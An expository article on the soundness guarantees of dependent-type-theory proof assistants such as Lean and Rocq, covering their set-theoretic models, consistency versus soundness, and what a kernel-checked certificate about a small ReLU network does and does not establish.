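# Soundness Guarantees of Dependent-Type-Theory Proof Assistants for Verifying AI Systems

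## What a proof assistant checks and what a certificate for an AI system claims

A proof assistant is a program that checks definitions and proofs written by people or AI systems. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are two of the best known. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to Lean's reference manual, he aimed to combine the high trust that a small logical core allows with the convenience of automatic tools. Mathematicians use proof assistants to check research mathematics, and engineers use them to prove properties of software. Some researchers now apply them to neural networks by writing a network as a mathematical function, stating a property of its outputs and proving it. The proof can serve as a certificate, which the builder of an AI system gives to a regulator, a customer or a colleague as evidence that the system has the property.

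The value of such a certificate depends on exactly what the computer checked. Lean and Rocq are both based on dependent type theory, a formal language in which types can depend on values, statements are types, and a proof of a statement is a term of that type. The examples below use Lean's notation; Rocq's theory is similar.

### Statements as types, proofs as terms

In type theory, every expression is called a term and has a type. The notation `3 : Nat` means that 3 is a natural number, and `f : Nat → Nat` means that f is a function from natural numbers to natural numbers. Lean's manual suggests thinking of a type as a set whose elements are its terms.

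Statements fit into the same scheme. A statement p is a type, and its elements are the proofs of p, so that a true statement is a type with an element and a false one is an empty type. The implication p → q is then a function type, because a proof of it is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. Lean's tutorial illustrates this with the statement "if p and q, then q and p", for which the following term is a proof:

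`fun h : p ∧ q => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)`

The term is a function that takes a proof h of p ∧ q. `And.right h` extracts a proof of q, `And.left h` extracts a proof of p, and `And.intro` combines them in that order. The computer checks the proof mechanically by working out the term's type, p ∧ q → q ∧ p, and comparing it with the statement. If the author had forgotten to swap the two parts, the term would have had the type p ∧ q → p ∧ q, and the comparison would have failed.

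"Not p" is the type p → False, where False is a statement that has no proof. Anything follows from a proof of False, so one such proof would make every theorem in the system worthless. A theory is consistent if it has no proof of False.

**Dependent function types** express "for every". Unlike an ordinary function, a dependent function can have an output type that varies with the input. A proof that every natural number is even or odd is a dependent function. Given 7, it returns a proof that 7 is even or odd, and given 8, a proof that 8 is. Types of data can also depend on values. `LengthList`, a function in Lean's manual, takes a type and a number n and computes the type of lists with exactly n entries. The list containing "Hello" and "there" belongs to `LengthList String 2`, and Lean reports a type error if the same list is used as a member of `LengthList String 5`.

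**Universes** are types whose members are types. They are necessary because types are themselves terms and so need types of their own. A single universe that contained everything, including itself, would make the theory inconsistent. The argument for this, Girard's paradox, is related to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. *Lean4Lean*, a set of slides by the logician Mario Carneiro (2024) on the theory behind Lean, explains that every type would have an element, and so every statement would have a proof. Rocq's manual gives this inconsistency as the reason for an infinite hierarchy of universes. In Lean, the universes are `Sort 0`, `Sort 1`, `Sort 2` and so on, and each is an element of the next.

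The lowest of them, `Sort 0`, is the **universe of propositions**, which Lean calls `Prop`. If what follows a "for every" is a proposition, Lean treats the whole as a proposition, whatever it ranges over. This is an exception to the normal rule, which places a "for every" type at least as high in the hierarchy as the types it ranges over. The natural numbers are a member of `Sort 1`, so under the normal rule "every natural number is even or odd" would also be in `Sort 1` and would not count as a proposition. Lean also treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, a rule known as proof irrelevance. For this reason Lean, with narrow exceptions, does not let a program compute data from a proof. If a program could extract the number from a proof of "some number has property P", two proofs might use 4 and 6, and since the proofs count as equal, 4 would have to equal 6.

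An **inductive type** is defined by listing its constructors, which are the ways to build an element. The natural numbers have two constructors, `zero` and `succ`, which takes a number to the next one. Lean uses these constructors to derive a recursor, a function that provides both induction and recursion. Given a result for zero and a way to get from the result for n to the result for n + 1, the recursor produces a result for every natural number. Lean defines most of logic in the same way. According to its manual, "and", "or" and "there exists" are inductive types in `Prop`. False is the inductive type with no constructors.

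Lean must reject declarations that would make its theory inconsistent. Carneiro's example is a type T with one constructor, which takes a function from T to a two-element type and returns an element of T. Each such function defines a subset of T, consisting of the elements it sends to the first of the two values. T would therefore have a separate element for each of its subsets, which Cantor's theorem rules out.

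**Definitional equality** is equality that the kernel decides by computation, without a proof. To compare two terms, the kernel may replace a defined name with its definition, substitute an argument into a function, or run a recursor on a constructor. Both sides of 1 + 1 = 2 compute to the same number, so `rfl` (for "reflexivity") proves it. Types compute as well. `LengthList String 2` unfolds to the type of a string paired with another string and an end marker, and a term that has one of these types automatically has the other. But proving that x + y = y + x for all natural numbers x and y takes induction, because neither side reduces to the other while x and y are unknown.

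Finally, **axioms** are terms that someone declares to exist without constructing them. Lean allows an axiom of any type, including `axiom unsound : False`, from which Lean's tutorial derives 1 = 0. Three axioms are standard in Lean. Propositional extensionality makes logically equivalent statements equal. The quotient axiom makes related elements equal in the type formed by merging them. The axiom of choice supplies an element of any type that has one, and Lean uses it to derive the classical principle that every statement is either true or false.

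### From source text to the kernel

Lean users write compact source text with familiar notation rather than writing large proof terms by hand. They omit whatever the computer can work out and use tactics, which are programs that construct proofs or parts of proofs. According to Lean's manual, a parser first turns the characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator then produces full terms by expanding abbreviations, filling in missing types and arguments, deciding which addition a plus sign stands for, and running the tactics. It also translates recursive definitions into the recursors described above or into other forms that the core theory allows, so that termination is settled before anything reaches the kernel.

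The kernel of a proof assistant accepts or rejects proof terms. Given a theorem's statement and a proposed proof term, it infers the term's type and tests whether that type is definitionally equal to the statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, describes this step as the point where the system establishes that a proof is correct. If the test succeeds, Lean adds the theorem to its accepted declarations, and later proofs may use it. The kernel also checks new definitions and the admissibility of inductive types, but it does not search for proofs.

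Because of this division of labour, only the kernel is meant to need trust. A tactic may run to thousands of lines and contain bugs, but all it can do for a theorem is propose a term. The kernel rejects the term if it is wrong, so bugs in the tactic do no harm to a proof that the kernel accepts. This design is called the de Bruijn criterion, and it applies to an AI system exactly as it does to a tactic. MIT lecture notes on Lean class code from language models, together with tactics and automation, as "untrusted search". A term that passes the kernel's check is no less valid if a model found it by a route that no person can follow, or after a thousand failures.

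Lean source can run arbitrary code during elaboration, and that code might tamper with the process around the kernel. Lean's manual therefore groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly malicious ones and recommends stricter checks for them than the tick marks in the editor. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that users must export the proof terms and check them outside Lean's usual pipeline if they want to trust only the kernel and the machine it runs on.

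The other qualification is that the elaborator also translates the statement, and the kernel checks the proof only against that translation. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, one contributor argues that this is little cause for worry, since a mistranslated statement would also have to pass the type check and remain provable in the way the author expected. The argument is persuasive for a person who has a particular proof in mind and would notice if it stopped working. It is weaker for an automatic search, which will accept any proof of whatever statement it receives. Even a faithful translation doesn't help if the author wrote the wrong statement.

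### A small network and a claim about it

A network small enough to check by hand shows what a certificate contains. It uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The network takes one number x, passes it through two such units and combines the results:

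N(x) = ReLU(x − 1/2) + ReLU(3/2 − x) − (1 − 2^-30)

The claim is that N(x) is positive for every rational number x from 1/2 to 3/2.

To prove it, take any such x. Since x is at least 1/2, the number x − 1/2 is not negative, and the first ReLU leaves it unchanged. Since x is at most 3/2, the same holds for 3/2 − x and the second ReLU. The two terms therefore add up to (x − 1/2) + (3/2 − x) = 1, because x cancels. What remains is

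N(x) = 1 − (1 − 2^-30) = 2^-30,

which is greater than zero. The output is the same everywhere in the range, and it is tiny, a little less than one billionth. In exact rational arithmetic a margin of that size is as good as any other.

Testing could never settle the claim in this form, since there are infinitely many rational numbers between 1/2 and 3/2. The proof covers them all at once. In Lean, after definitions of ReLU and N over the rational numbers ℚ, the claim is the type

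`∀ x : ℚ, 1/2 ≤ x → x ≤ 3/2 → 0 < N x`

and a proof is a dependent function with three inputs: a rational number x, a proof that x is at least 1/2, and a proof that x is at most 3/2. It returns a proof that N(x) is positive. The argument just given, once the elaborator has turned it into a term, is the body of that function.

### From acceptance to behaviour

Suppose the network runs inside a device that acts only when the output is positive, and the manufacturer cites the theorem as a reason to believe that the device will act on every input in the range. The type displayed above refers to rational numbers and a function N, but not to the file that stores the weights, the processor that does the arithmetic or the sensor that supplies x. *Type Checking in Lean 4* reproduces Carneiro's list of what a Lean user takes on trust, from the soundness of the logic to the hardware. A claim about a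 deployed AI system requires trust in more than the items on that list.

The assumptions can fail in two ways. An unsound theory, a false axiom or a faulty kernel could let the system accept a statement that is false. A badly chosen definition, a rounding error or an unexpected input leaves the theorem true, but the theorem then no longer supports the claim about the device. To get from "the kernel accepted this" to "the deployed system behaves so", all of the following must hold:

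1. **The theory is sound:** every statement that its rules can derive is true in the intended model, which for Lean interprets types as sets.
2. **The axioms hold:** the proof relies on no axiom that is false in that model.
3. **The kernel follows the theory:** the program accepts only what the rules allow, which nobody can take for granted, since Carneiro, in *Lean4Lean*, a later paper with the same title as the slides, reports that soundness bugs crept into the kernel of Lean 4.
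4. **The statement means what its authors intended:** the formal definitions of N, of the range and of "positive" express the property that the manufacturer claims.
5. **The formal network matches the one that runs:** the device computes the function in the theorem, despite the file conversions and the floating-point rounding that George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, a framework for neural networks in Lean, name as sources of mismatch.
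6. **The assumptions about the world hold:** the inputs that the device meets do lie between 1/2 and 3/2, and a positive output does make it act.

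## Interpreting the type theory in set theory

Lean's rules determine which terms have which types, but they do not refer to truth. To show that the rules never lead to a false statement, logicians build a set-theoretic model. They assign a set to every type and an element of that set to every term, then check each rule against the assignment. Carneiro did this for Lean in his thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean* (2019). *Proof-Irrelevant Model of CC with Predicative Induction and Judgmental Equality* (Lee and Werner, 2011) builds a similar model for the theory behind Rocq and compares the method with truth tables. A truth table gives a formula's value for every assignment of true or false to its variables, computing each value from the values of the formula's parts. The model works the same way, except that variables can also stand for numbers, functions and types.

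### Assignments and values

A term such as x − 1/2 has a value only once x has one. A **context** lists the variables in scope with their types, and an assignment gives each variable an element of the set for its type. Types can mention earlier variables, so one builds an assignment from left to right. In the context x : ℚ, h : 1/2 ≤ x, one first picks a rational number q as the value of x, then an element of the set for "1/2 ≤ q" as the value of h. No assignment gives x the value 0, because 1/2 ≤ 0 is false and the set for a false statement is empty. A context without variables has only the empty assignment.

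Write ⟦t⟧(γ) for the value of t under the assignment γ, and (γ, a) for γ extended with the value a for one more variable x. The symbol • is a fixed object that serves as the value of every proof. The main clauses of the model are these:

| Expression | Value under γ |
|---|---|
| a variable x | the element that γ assigns to x |
| `Prop` | {∅, {•}} |
| `Sort n`, for n ≥ 1 | V(κₙ), a very large set described below |
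| `fun x : A => t` | • if t is a proof; otherwise the function that sends each a in ⟦A⟧(γ) to ⟦t⟧(γ, a) |
| `f a` | • if `f a` is a proof; otherwise the value of the function ⟦f⟧(γ) at ⟦a⟧(γ) |
| `∀ x : A, B`, where B is not a proposition | the set of all functions g on ⟦A⟧(γ) such that g(a) is in ⟦B⟧(γ, a) for every a |
| `∀ x : A, B`, where B is a proposition | {•} if ⟦B⟧(γ, a) = {•} for every a in ⟦A⟧(γ); otherwise ∅ |

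So a true proposition denotes {•} and a false one denotes the empty set, ∅. The last row also covers implication, which is the case where A is a proposition and B does not mention x. In that case, `A → B` denotes ∅ only if A is true and B is false, as in a truth table.

Several clauses of the interpretation depend on whether a term is a proof. Carneiro decides this by the universe of the term's type, which works only if a term cannot have types in two different universes. He has since found a gap in his proof that this cannot happen. A later section covers the gap and the Lean 4 features that the 2019 model omits.

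### Universes and inaccessible cardinals

Set theorists arrange sets in stages. V(0) is empty, V(α + 1) contains every subset of V(α), and a limit stage contains everything in the stages before it. The model uses the stages V(κ₁), V(κ₂) and so on for the universes above `Prop`, where κ₁ < κ₂ < … are inaccessible cardinals. An uncountable cardinal κ is inaccessible if it has two properties. First, any set with fewer than κ elements also has fewer than κ subsets. Second, κ is regular, meaning that the union of fewer than κ sets, each with fewer than κ elements, has fewer than κ elements.

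Lean's typing rules require a universe with all of these properties. `Nat` belongs to `Sort 1`, so the set that interprets `Sort 1` must have an infinite member. The type of all subsets of a type is in the same universe as that type, so the set must also be closed under power sets.

Dependent function types require regularity. Let F(0) be the natural numbers and let F(n + 1) be the set of all subsets of F(n). Every F(n) is in `Sort 1`, and by Lean's rules the type `∀ n, F n` is in `Sort 1` too. V(ω + ω), the first limit stage after V(ω), would require weaker assumptions than V(κ₁), but it cannot replace V(κ₁) here. It is closed under power sets and contains every F(n), but a function that picks one element from each F(n) can pick from later and later stages, and such a function first appears only after stage ω + ω. An inaccessible κ avoids this problem. If A and all the sets B(a) are in V(κ),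 then there are fewer than κ sets B(a), so by regularity they all lie in some stage before κ, and the set of functions appears a few stages later.

If ZFC, the standard axiom system of set theory, is consistent, it cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists. When κ is an inaccessible cardinal, V(κ) satisfies all the axioms of ZFC, so a proof in ZFC that such a κ exists would also give a proof in ZFC that ZFC is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out. Anyone who relies on the model must therefore assume, in addition to ZFC, that inaccessible cardinals exist.

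### Why all proofs of a proposition have the same value

A set-theoretic model requires proof irrelevance. Suppose some proposition B had two different proofs in the model. Lean counts `∀ X : Sort 1, B` as a proposition too, no matter how large `Sort 1` is. If this type denoted a set of functions, as other function types do, it would have at least 2^κ₁ elements, because V(κ₁), the set that interprets `Sort 1`, has κ₁ members and a function can choose either proof of B for each of them. But `Prop` is a member of `Sort 1`, so the set for each proposition lies in V(κ₁) and has fewer than κ₁ elements. A proposition can therefore have at most one proof in the model. Lee and Werner trace the general result to John Reynolds (1984), who found the same obstacle in much weaker type systems that allow this kind of quantification.

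The interpretation needs one further adjustment so that every true proposition denotes the same set. If B is true, there is only one function from the set for A to {•}, but this function is a different object for each A. The clauses for functions and applications therefore replace all such functions with •.

### Inductive types as sets of trees

Lean lets users declare an unlimited variety of inductive types, so a model with a separate clause for each would be unmanageable. Carneiro reduces the inductive types of his theory to a handful of simple types and one general form, the W-type. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino restate the model in this form and work out its interpretation of the natural numbers.

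A W-type is a type of trees. It is defined by a type A of labels and, for each label a, a type B(a). A tree consists of a label a at the root and one subtree for each element of B(a). The natural numbers need two labels, `zero` and `succ`. B(`zero`) is empty, so a `zero` node has no subtrees. B(`succ`) has one element, so a `succ` node has one subtree. The number 2 is a `succ` node above a `succ` node above a `zero` node.

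In the model, a tree is a pair (a, g), where a is a label and g is a function from B(a) to trees. The construction of the set of trees starts from the empty set. Each step adds all pairs (a, g) for which the values of g are already in the set, and the construction stops when a step adds nothing new.

It remains to show that this happens early enough for the set of trees to be a member of V(κ), not just a subset. Because κ is inaccessible, there is a regular cardinal λ below κ that is larger than every B(a). Suppose all the subtrees of a pair (a, g) are present by step λ. There are fewer than λ of them, so by regularity they were all present at some step before λ, and the pair itself was added by step λ. Nothing new therefore appears after step λ. For the natural numbers, every B(a) is finite, so λ can be ω.

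The recursor also has a natural interpretation as a way to define a function step by step, since the function's value at a tree depends on its values at the subtrees, which appeared at earlier steps. The recursor's computation rules then hold by construction. The step-by-step construction of types also gives a reason for Lean's ban on the type T with a constructor from functions T → {0, 1} to T. Because T always has more subsets than elements, the construction would never stop.

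In the model, the set for an inductive proposition depends only on whether a proof exists. The set for "there exists an x with property P" is {•} if some element has the property, and the set for x = y is {•} if x and y denote the same element. A proof of x = y lets a Lean user turn an element of a type C(x) into an element of C(y). In the model, C(x) and C(y) are then the same set, so the operation returns the element unchanged.

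### The three standard axioms

For each of Lean's three standard axioms, the model has to supply an element of the corresponding set.

Propositional extensionality holds because a proposition has only two possible values, ∅ and {•}. If p implies q and q implies p, then both denote ∅ or both denote {•}, so they are equal as sets.

For a quotient, start with a type A and a relation r on it. The model uses the smallest equivalence relation that contains r and takes the set of its equivalence classes. Related elements fall into the same class, as the axiom requires. If a function on A gives equal results for related elements, it is constant on each class and so yields a function on classes, with the right value at the class of each element. The set of classes is a set of subsets of A and stays in the same universe. (For a proposition there is nothing to merge, and the quotient is the proposition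 itself.)

Lean's axiom of choice turns a proof that a type has an element into an element of that type. In the model, the proof has the value •, which doesn't specify which element to take. The model therefore uses a function, supplied by ZFC's axiom of choice, that picks an element from each non-empty set in V(κₙ). If the type is empty, there is no such proof, so the model doesn't need to provide an element.

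The axioms are therefore true in the model and require no further assumptions. Carneiro notes that his soundness proof covers the theory with all three included.

### The soundness theorem

The theorem has three parts. They hold for every context and every assignment γ for that context.

1. If A is a proposition, ⟦A⟧(γ) is ∅ or {•}, and every proof of A has the value •.
2. If t has type A, then ⟦t⟧(γ) is an element of ⟦A⟧(γ).
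3. If t and u are definitionally equal, then ⟦t⟧(γ) = ⟦u⟧(γ).

Carneiro adds a condition to the second and third parts. For each derivation there is a number k such that the conclusion holds if at least k inaccessible cardinals exist. A derivation has finitely many steps and mentions finitely many universes, so no single theorem in Lean depends on infinitely many inaccessibles.

The proof goes by induction on the derivation. One assumes the theorem for the premises of the last rule and proves it for the conclusion, using the largest of the numbers k that the premises require. Throughout, the proof relies on a fact about substitution. Let B[a/x] be the result of putting a term a in place of the variable x in B, and let α = ⟦a⟧(γ). Then

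⟦B[a/x]⟧(γ) = ⟦B⟧(γ, α).

In other words, substituting the term for x gives the same result as assigning the term's value to x. If B is the variable x, both sides equal α. In every other case, the clauses compute the value of B from the values of its parts, so if the equation holds for the parts, it holds for B. Substitution does not move a type to another universe, so the same clause applies on both sides.

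**Application.** The rule gives `f a` the type B[a/x] when f has type `∀ x : A, B` and a has type A. By the induction hypothesis, ⟦f⟧(γ) is in the set for `∀ x : A, B`, and α = ⟦a⟧(γ) is in ⟦A⟧(γ).

Suppose first that B is not a proposition. Then ⟦f⟧(γ) is a function whose value at α lies in ⟦B⟧(γ, α). That value is ⟦f a⟧(γ) by the clause for applications, and ⟦B⟧(γ, α) = ⟦B[a/x]⟧(γ) by the fact about substitution. So ⟦f a⟧(γ) is in ⟦B[a/x]⟧(γ).

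If B is a proposition, then `f a` is a proof and has the value •. The set for `∀ x : A, B` contains ⟦f⟧(γ), so it is not empty. By the last clause of the table, ⟦B⟧(γ, a′) = {•} for every a′ in ⟦A⟧(γ). In particular, ⟦B⟧(γ, α) = {•}, and by substitution ⟦B[a/x]⟧(γ) = {•}, which contains •.

**Conversion.** A term t of type A also has type B if A and B are definitionally equal. This rule allows a pair of strings with an end marker to count as a `LengthList String 2`. By the induction hypotheses for typing and definitional equality respectively, ⟦t⟧(γ) is in ⟦A⟧(γ), and ⟦A⟧(γ) and ⟦B⟧(γ) are the same set. Hence ⟦t⟧(γ) is in ⟦B⟧(γ).

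The case is short because it relies on the third part of the theorem, where every rule of definitional equality has to correspond to a real equality between elements. The most important rule lets the kernel substitute an argument into a function, which turns `(fun x : A => t) a` into t[a/x]. If t is a proof, both sides have the value •. Otherwise the left side is the function that sends each a′ to ⟦t⟧(γ, a′), evaluated at α. This gives ⟦t⟧(γ, α), which equals ⟦t[a/x]⟧(γ) by substitution. Proof irrelevance holds because any two proofs of a proposition have the value •. A defined name has the same value as its definition. The construction above establishes the rule for recursors and the computation rule for quotients that Lean's manual also lists.

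### Why False has no proof

False has no constructors, so its set is empty. If a term e proved False without any hypotheses, ⟦e⟧ would be an element of that empty set by the second part of the theorem, so no such proof exists. Lee and Werner, whose system has no inductive propositions, define False as `∀ p : Prop, p` and get the same result. This statement would denote {•} only if every proposition did, but a proposition can also denote ∅, so the statement denotes ∅.

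This makes Lean's consistency as secure as the set theory used in the proof. If someone derived False in Lean, a logician could turn the derivation into a contradiction in ZFC plus k inaccessible cardinals, for some k.

A cleverer model could not do without the inaccessibles, because Lean can itself model set theories that include them. Benjamin Werner's *Sets in Types, Types in Sets* (1997) showed how to build models of set theory inside type theory. In Bresolin and Mamino's presentation, a set is a tree whose subtrees are its members. The type of such trees has one constructor, which takes a type A from some universe and a function from A to trees. Two trees count as equal if every subtree of each is equal to some subtree of the other, and x is a member of y if it equals one of y's subtrees. With choice added, these trees satisfy the axioms of ZFC, and with more universes they also satisfy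 the statement that there are n inaccessible cardinals. Lean can do this for every n. So if Lean is consistent, then so is ZFC with any finite number of inaccessibles, and no proof of Lean's consistency can rest on a weaker theory. The abstract of Carneiro's thesis, reproduced in Broekhoff's seminar slides *Don't trust, verify* (2025), accordingly calls the result optimal and describes the assumption as relatively weak for a large-cardinal assumption.

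Bresolin and Mamino write ZFC∞ for ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals and describe it as equiconsistent with Lean's theory, meaning that if either is consistent, so is the other. This is right if ZFC∞ has a separate axiom for each n that there are at least n inaccessibles, which is how Carneiro formulates it. A single axiom that there are infinitely many would give a stronger theory, because it would prove that ZFC with all the separate axioms is consistent.

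### Unpacking the claim about the network

The theorem about the small network was

`∀ x : ℚ, 1/2 ≤ x → x ≤ 3/2 → 0 < N x`

and the clauses turn it into a statement about ordinary numbers.

Lean represents a rational number by an integer numerator m, a natural number d as denominator, a proof that d is not zero and a proof that m and d have no common factor. The set for ℚ therefore consists of the tuples (m, d, •, •) that satisfy both conditions. Because each proof has only one possible value, •, each rational number has exactly one tuple, given by its fraction in lowest terms.

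The term N denotes a function on this set. By the clauses for functions and applications, it sends q to

max(0, q − 1/2) + max(0, 3/2 − q) − (1 − 2^-30).

We can interpret the statement from the inside out, with q as the value of x. The proposition `0 < N x` denotes {•} if N(q) is positive and ∅ otherwise. The proposition `x ≤ 3/2 → 0 < N x` denotes ∅ exactly when q is at most 3/2 and N(q) is not positive. For q = 2, it denotes {•} whatever N(2) is. With the other condition in front, the proposition denotes ∅ exactly when q is between 1/2 and 3/2 and N(q) is not positive. The quantifier `∀ x : ℚ` then gives {•} exactly when no rational q produces ∅.

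If the rules allow a proof e of the statement, ⟦e⟧ is an element of this set, so the set is {•}. It follows that N(q) is positive for every rational number q from 1/2 to 3/2. This conclusion doesn't mention types or proof terms, so a reader can understand it without knowing about Lean.

The argument assumes that Lean's addition, multiplication and order denote the ordinary ones. Bresolin and Mamino prove this for the natural numbers. They give a one-to-one correspondence between the trees that represent natural numbers and the natural numbers of ordinary set theory, and show that it respects zero, successor, addition and multiplication. They then go through the clauses as above to show that any statement about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers denotes a set containing • exactly when the statement is true in set theory. Lean defines arithmetic on ℚ by integer arithmetic on numerators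 and denominators, so extending the proof to the rationals takes more bookkeeping but no new idea. Consistency alone does not guarantee this agreement with set theory, as the next section explains.

### The models for Rocq and a dispute about recursion

The models for Rocq's theory differ from Carneiro's mainly because Rocq lets a proposition also count as a member of the higher universes, which is a problem for a model that treats propositions separately. Lee and Werner give the example of a function I that sends a type A to the type A → A, applied to a true proposition P. If P counts as a proposition, then P → P is a proposition too and denotes {•}. If P counts as a type in `Type 0`, then P → P denotes the set whose only element is the function from {•} to {•}. These sets are different, so the expression has no definite value.

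Lee and Werner avoid the conflict with an encoding of functions due to Peter Aczel. It stores a pair (x, z) for every element z of f(x), instead of the single pair (x, f(x)). Applying an encoded function to x means collecting every z paired with x. If • is the empty set, a function that always returns • produces no pairs, so its encoding is also •. Functions between proofs therefore collapse to • without a special rule, and the same clause covers propositions and other types. However, the encoding no longer determines the function's domain. Lee and Werner recover this information by working with a version of the type theory in which every equation between terms also includes their type.

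They interpret inductive types by sets of rules. For the natural numbers, one rule puts zero into the set and, for each v, another rule adds the successor of v once v is in the set. The type denotes the smallest set that obeys all the rules. This is similar to the construction of trees above.

Timany and Sozeau (2017), in *Consistency of the Predicative Calculus of Cumulative Inductive Constructions (pCuIC)*, extended the model to a newer feature of Rocq, which allows an inductive type at one universe level to count as a subtype of the same type at another. They also objected to Lee and Werner's earlier proof. Rocq users write recursive functions directly, and Rocq accepts such a function only if each recursive call has a smaller argument. But some calls become visible only after a step of computation, as `f m` does in `(fun g => g m) f`. Finding every call therefore requires, in general,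 normalizing the function's body, which means computing until no further step is possible. Timany and Sozeau concluded that Lee and Werner apparently meant to assume that this always terminates. That would make the proof circular, since normalization already implies the soundness that the model was supposed to establish. Timany and Sozeau's own system has only eliminators, the counterpart of Lean's recursors, in which the recursive calls are explicit.

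The charge does not apply to the system Lee and Werner defined. By their description, a recursive function f may occur in its own definition only if it is given enough arguments and the argument it recurses on is structurally smaller. The hidden call above fails this condition because f has no argument there. The soundness proof proceeds by induction on derivations and does not assume normalization. Lee and Werner present avoiding a normalization proof as an advantage of their approach.

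The objection does show that the model covers fewer functions than Rocq accepts. As a reply in the Rocq forum thread *Does proof of coq consistency need axiom of choice?* points out, Rocq normalizes function bodies before it checks termination, so Lee and Werner's rules do not describe it exactly. The reply also suggests that if normalization failed, the type checker would at worst run forever, which would not endanger consistency. That seems right, because if the computation does finish for a particular function, the new body is definitionally equal to the old one, so in the model a function that satisfies the new equation also satisfies the old one.

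Lee and Werner's proof also has a weakness concerning inductive types. The forum thread quotes Timany's doctoral thesis, which uses the axiom of choice only to show that the set for an inductive type is a member of the set for its universe. Timany could not find a proof of this in Lee and Werner's paper, which works without choice. The construction of trees given earlier uses choice at the same step, to guarantee that a suitable regular cardinal λ exists below κ. Lee and Werner also make a slip in numbering when they assign V(ω) to the lowest universe above the propositions. V(ω) contains only finite sets, so the set of natural numbers is not a member of it. Starting from an uncountable inaccessible cardinal, as Timany and Sozeau do, fixes this.

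Most of this does not matter to someone who relies on a Lean proof. Lean does not treat propositions as members of the higher universes. Its elaborator translates recursive definitions into recursors before they reach the kernel, so the model needs to interpret only recursors. And Lean's axiom of choice already requires choice in the model.

### A proof term that never stops computing

An older way to prove a type theory consistent uses no large sets. One shows that every term reaches a normal form after finitely many steps of computation, then checks that no term in normal form could be a proof of False. Carneiro listed a proof of normalization among his plans for Lean in 2019. That same year, *Failure of Normalization in Impredicative Type Theory with Proof-Irrelevant Propositional Equality* (Abel and Coquand, 2019) showed that normalization fails for theories of this kind, which also refuted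 a conjecture Werner had published in 2008.

Broekhoff spells out a version that uses a weak form of propositional extensionality. Let ⊤ stand for the proposition `∀ A : Prop, A → A`, which is obviously true, and let `id` be the identity function from ⊤ to ⊤. The operation `cast X Y e d` turns a proof d of X into a proof of Y, given a proof e that X = Y. Now define:

`δ := fun z : ⊤ => z (⊤ → ⊤) id z`

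`ω := fun (A : Prop) (a : A) => cast (⊤ → ⊤) A e δ`

`Ω := δ ω`

In the second line, e is a proof that the proposition ⊤ → ⊤ equals A. It exists because both propositions are true, the first by `id` and the second by a, and extensionality makes true propositions equal. The terms δ, ω and Ω are all well typed, with δ a proof of ⊤ → ⊤ and both ω and Ω proofs of ⊤.

To compute Ω, we first substitute ω for z in δ, which gives `ω (⊤ → ⊤) id ω`. By the definition of ω, this becomes `cast (⊤ → ⊤) (⊤ → ⊤) e δ ω`. By proof irrelevance, e is equal to the trivial proof that ⊤ → ⊤ equals itself, so the cast disappears and leaves δ. The result is `δ ω`, which is Ω again, so the computation never terminates.

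The non-termination of Ω does not affect the model. The terms δ, ω and Ω are proofs, so each has the value •, as does every expression reached during the computation. Each step therefore corresponds to the equation • = •. The soundness proof uses induction on the finite derivation that gives Ω its type, so it does not depend on the computation terminating. Ω proves only ⊤, and Abel and Coquand say that the loop does not threaten consistency. A kernel that tried to compute Ω fully would run until it was stopped, without accepting anything.

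## Which accepted statements must be true

In 2023 a user asked in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* whether Lean is sound, meaning that every provable theorem is true. Carneiro answered yes and summarized the known result as consistency relative to ZFC with countably many inaccessible cardinals. But consistency is weaker than soundness, because a consistent theory has no proof of False but may still prove other false statements.

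Bresolin and Mamino give an example of a consistent theory that proves a false statement, assuming ZFC is consistent. Con(ZFC) is the statement that no proof from the axioms of ZFC ends in a contradiction. Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so one can number them, and Con(ZFC) becomes the statement that no natural number encodes a proof of a contradiction. The example theory is ZFC with the negation, ¬Con(ZFC), added as an axiom. If this theory were inconsistent, ZFC would refute ¬Con(ZFC) and so prove Con(ZFC), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The theory is therefore consistent, but it proves the false statement ¬Con(ZFC) immediately, because that statement is an axiom.

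No contradiction arises because the theory never proves that a particular number encodes the faulty proof. For 0, 1, 2 and every other number one could write down, it proves that the number does not encode the faulty proof. In a model of the theory, the number that encodes the "proof" is larger than all of these.

### Claims that one calculation could refute

Consistency is enough for statements of the form "every natural number passes this check", where the check is a calculation that always ends. Suppose `check` is an ordinary program that takes a number and returns true or false, and Lean accepts a proof of

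`∀ n : Nat, check n = true`

If the statement were false, some number, say 57, would fail the check. Then `check 57` would compute to `false`, and `rfl` would prove `check 57 = false`. But the theorem, applied to 57, gives `check 57 = true`. Together these yield `false = true`, from which Lean derives `False`. So if Lean is consistent, every number passes.

The argument requires only that the theory can carry out the calculation, so it applies even to ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC). If ZFC is consistent, every statement of this form that ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) proves is true.

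The claim about the small network, that N(x) is positive for every rational x from 1/2 to 3/2, has this form because the rational numbers can be listed as q₀, q₁, q₂ and so on. The check for n passes if qₙ is outside that range or N(qₙ) is positive, which takes a few additions and comparisons of fractions to determine. If the check failed for some n, Lean could prove by arithmetic that N(qₙ) is not positive, and combining this with the theorem would give a proof of False. Someone who doubts that inaccessible cardinals exist can therefore accept the theorem, as long as they believe that assuming these cardinals exist leads to no contradiction.

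Engineers often state such claims for real numbers, which nobody can list. But if a claim about a ReLU network with rational weights fails anywhere in a range of inputs with rational endpoints, it also fails at a rational input. This is because the network is linear on each of finitely many pieces of the range, so it takes its smallest value at a corner of one of them, and the corners have rational coordinates.

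For networks that use functions such as the exponential, a calculation gives the output only to some number of digits. This is enough to refute a false bound N(x) ≥ c, with c rational, because N(x) < c at some rational x and enough digits will show it. But no number of digits can show that an output is exactly zero, so if the strict claim N(x) > 0 is proved, consistency guarantees only that N(x) ≥ 0. An author can avoid this problem by stating a positive margin, N(x) ≥ c with c > 0.

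### Claims that something eventually happens

A program can go through all proofs in ZFC, one after another, and stop when it finds a contradiction. ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) proves that this program halts, but the program runs forever if ZFC is consistent.

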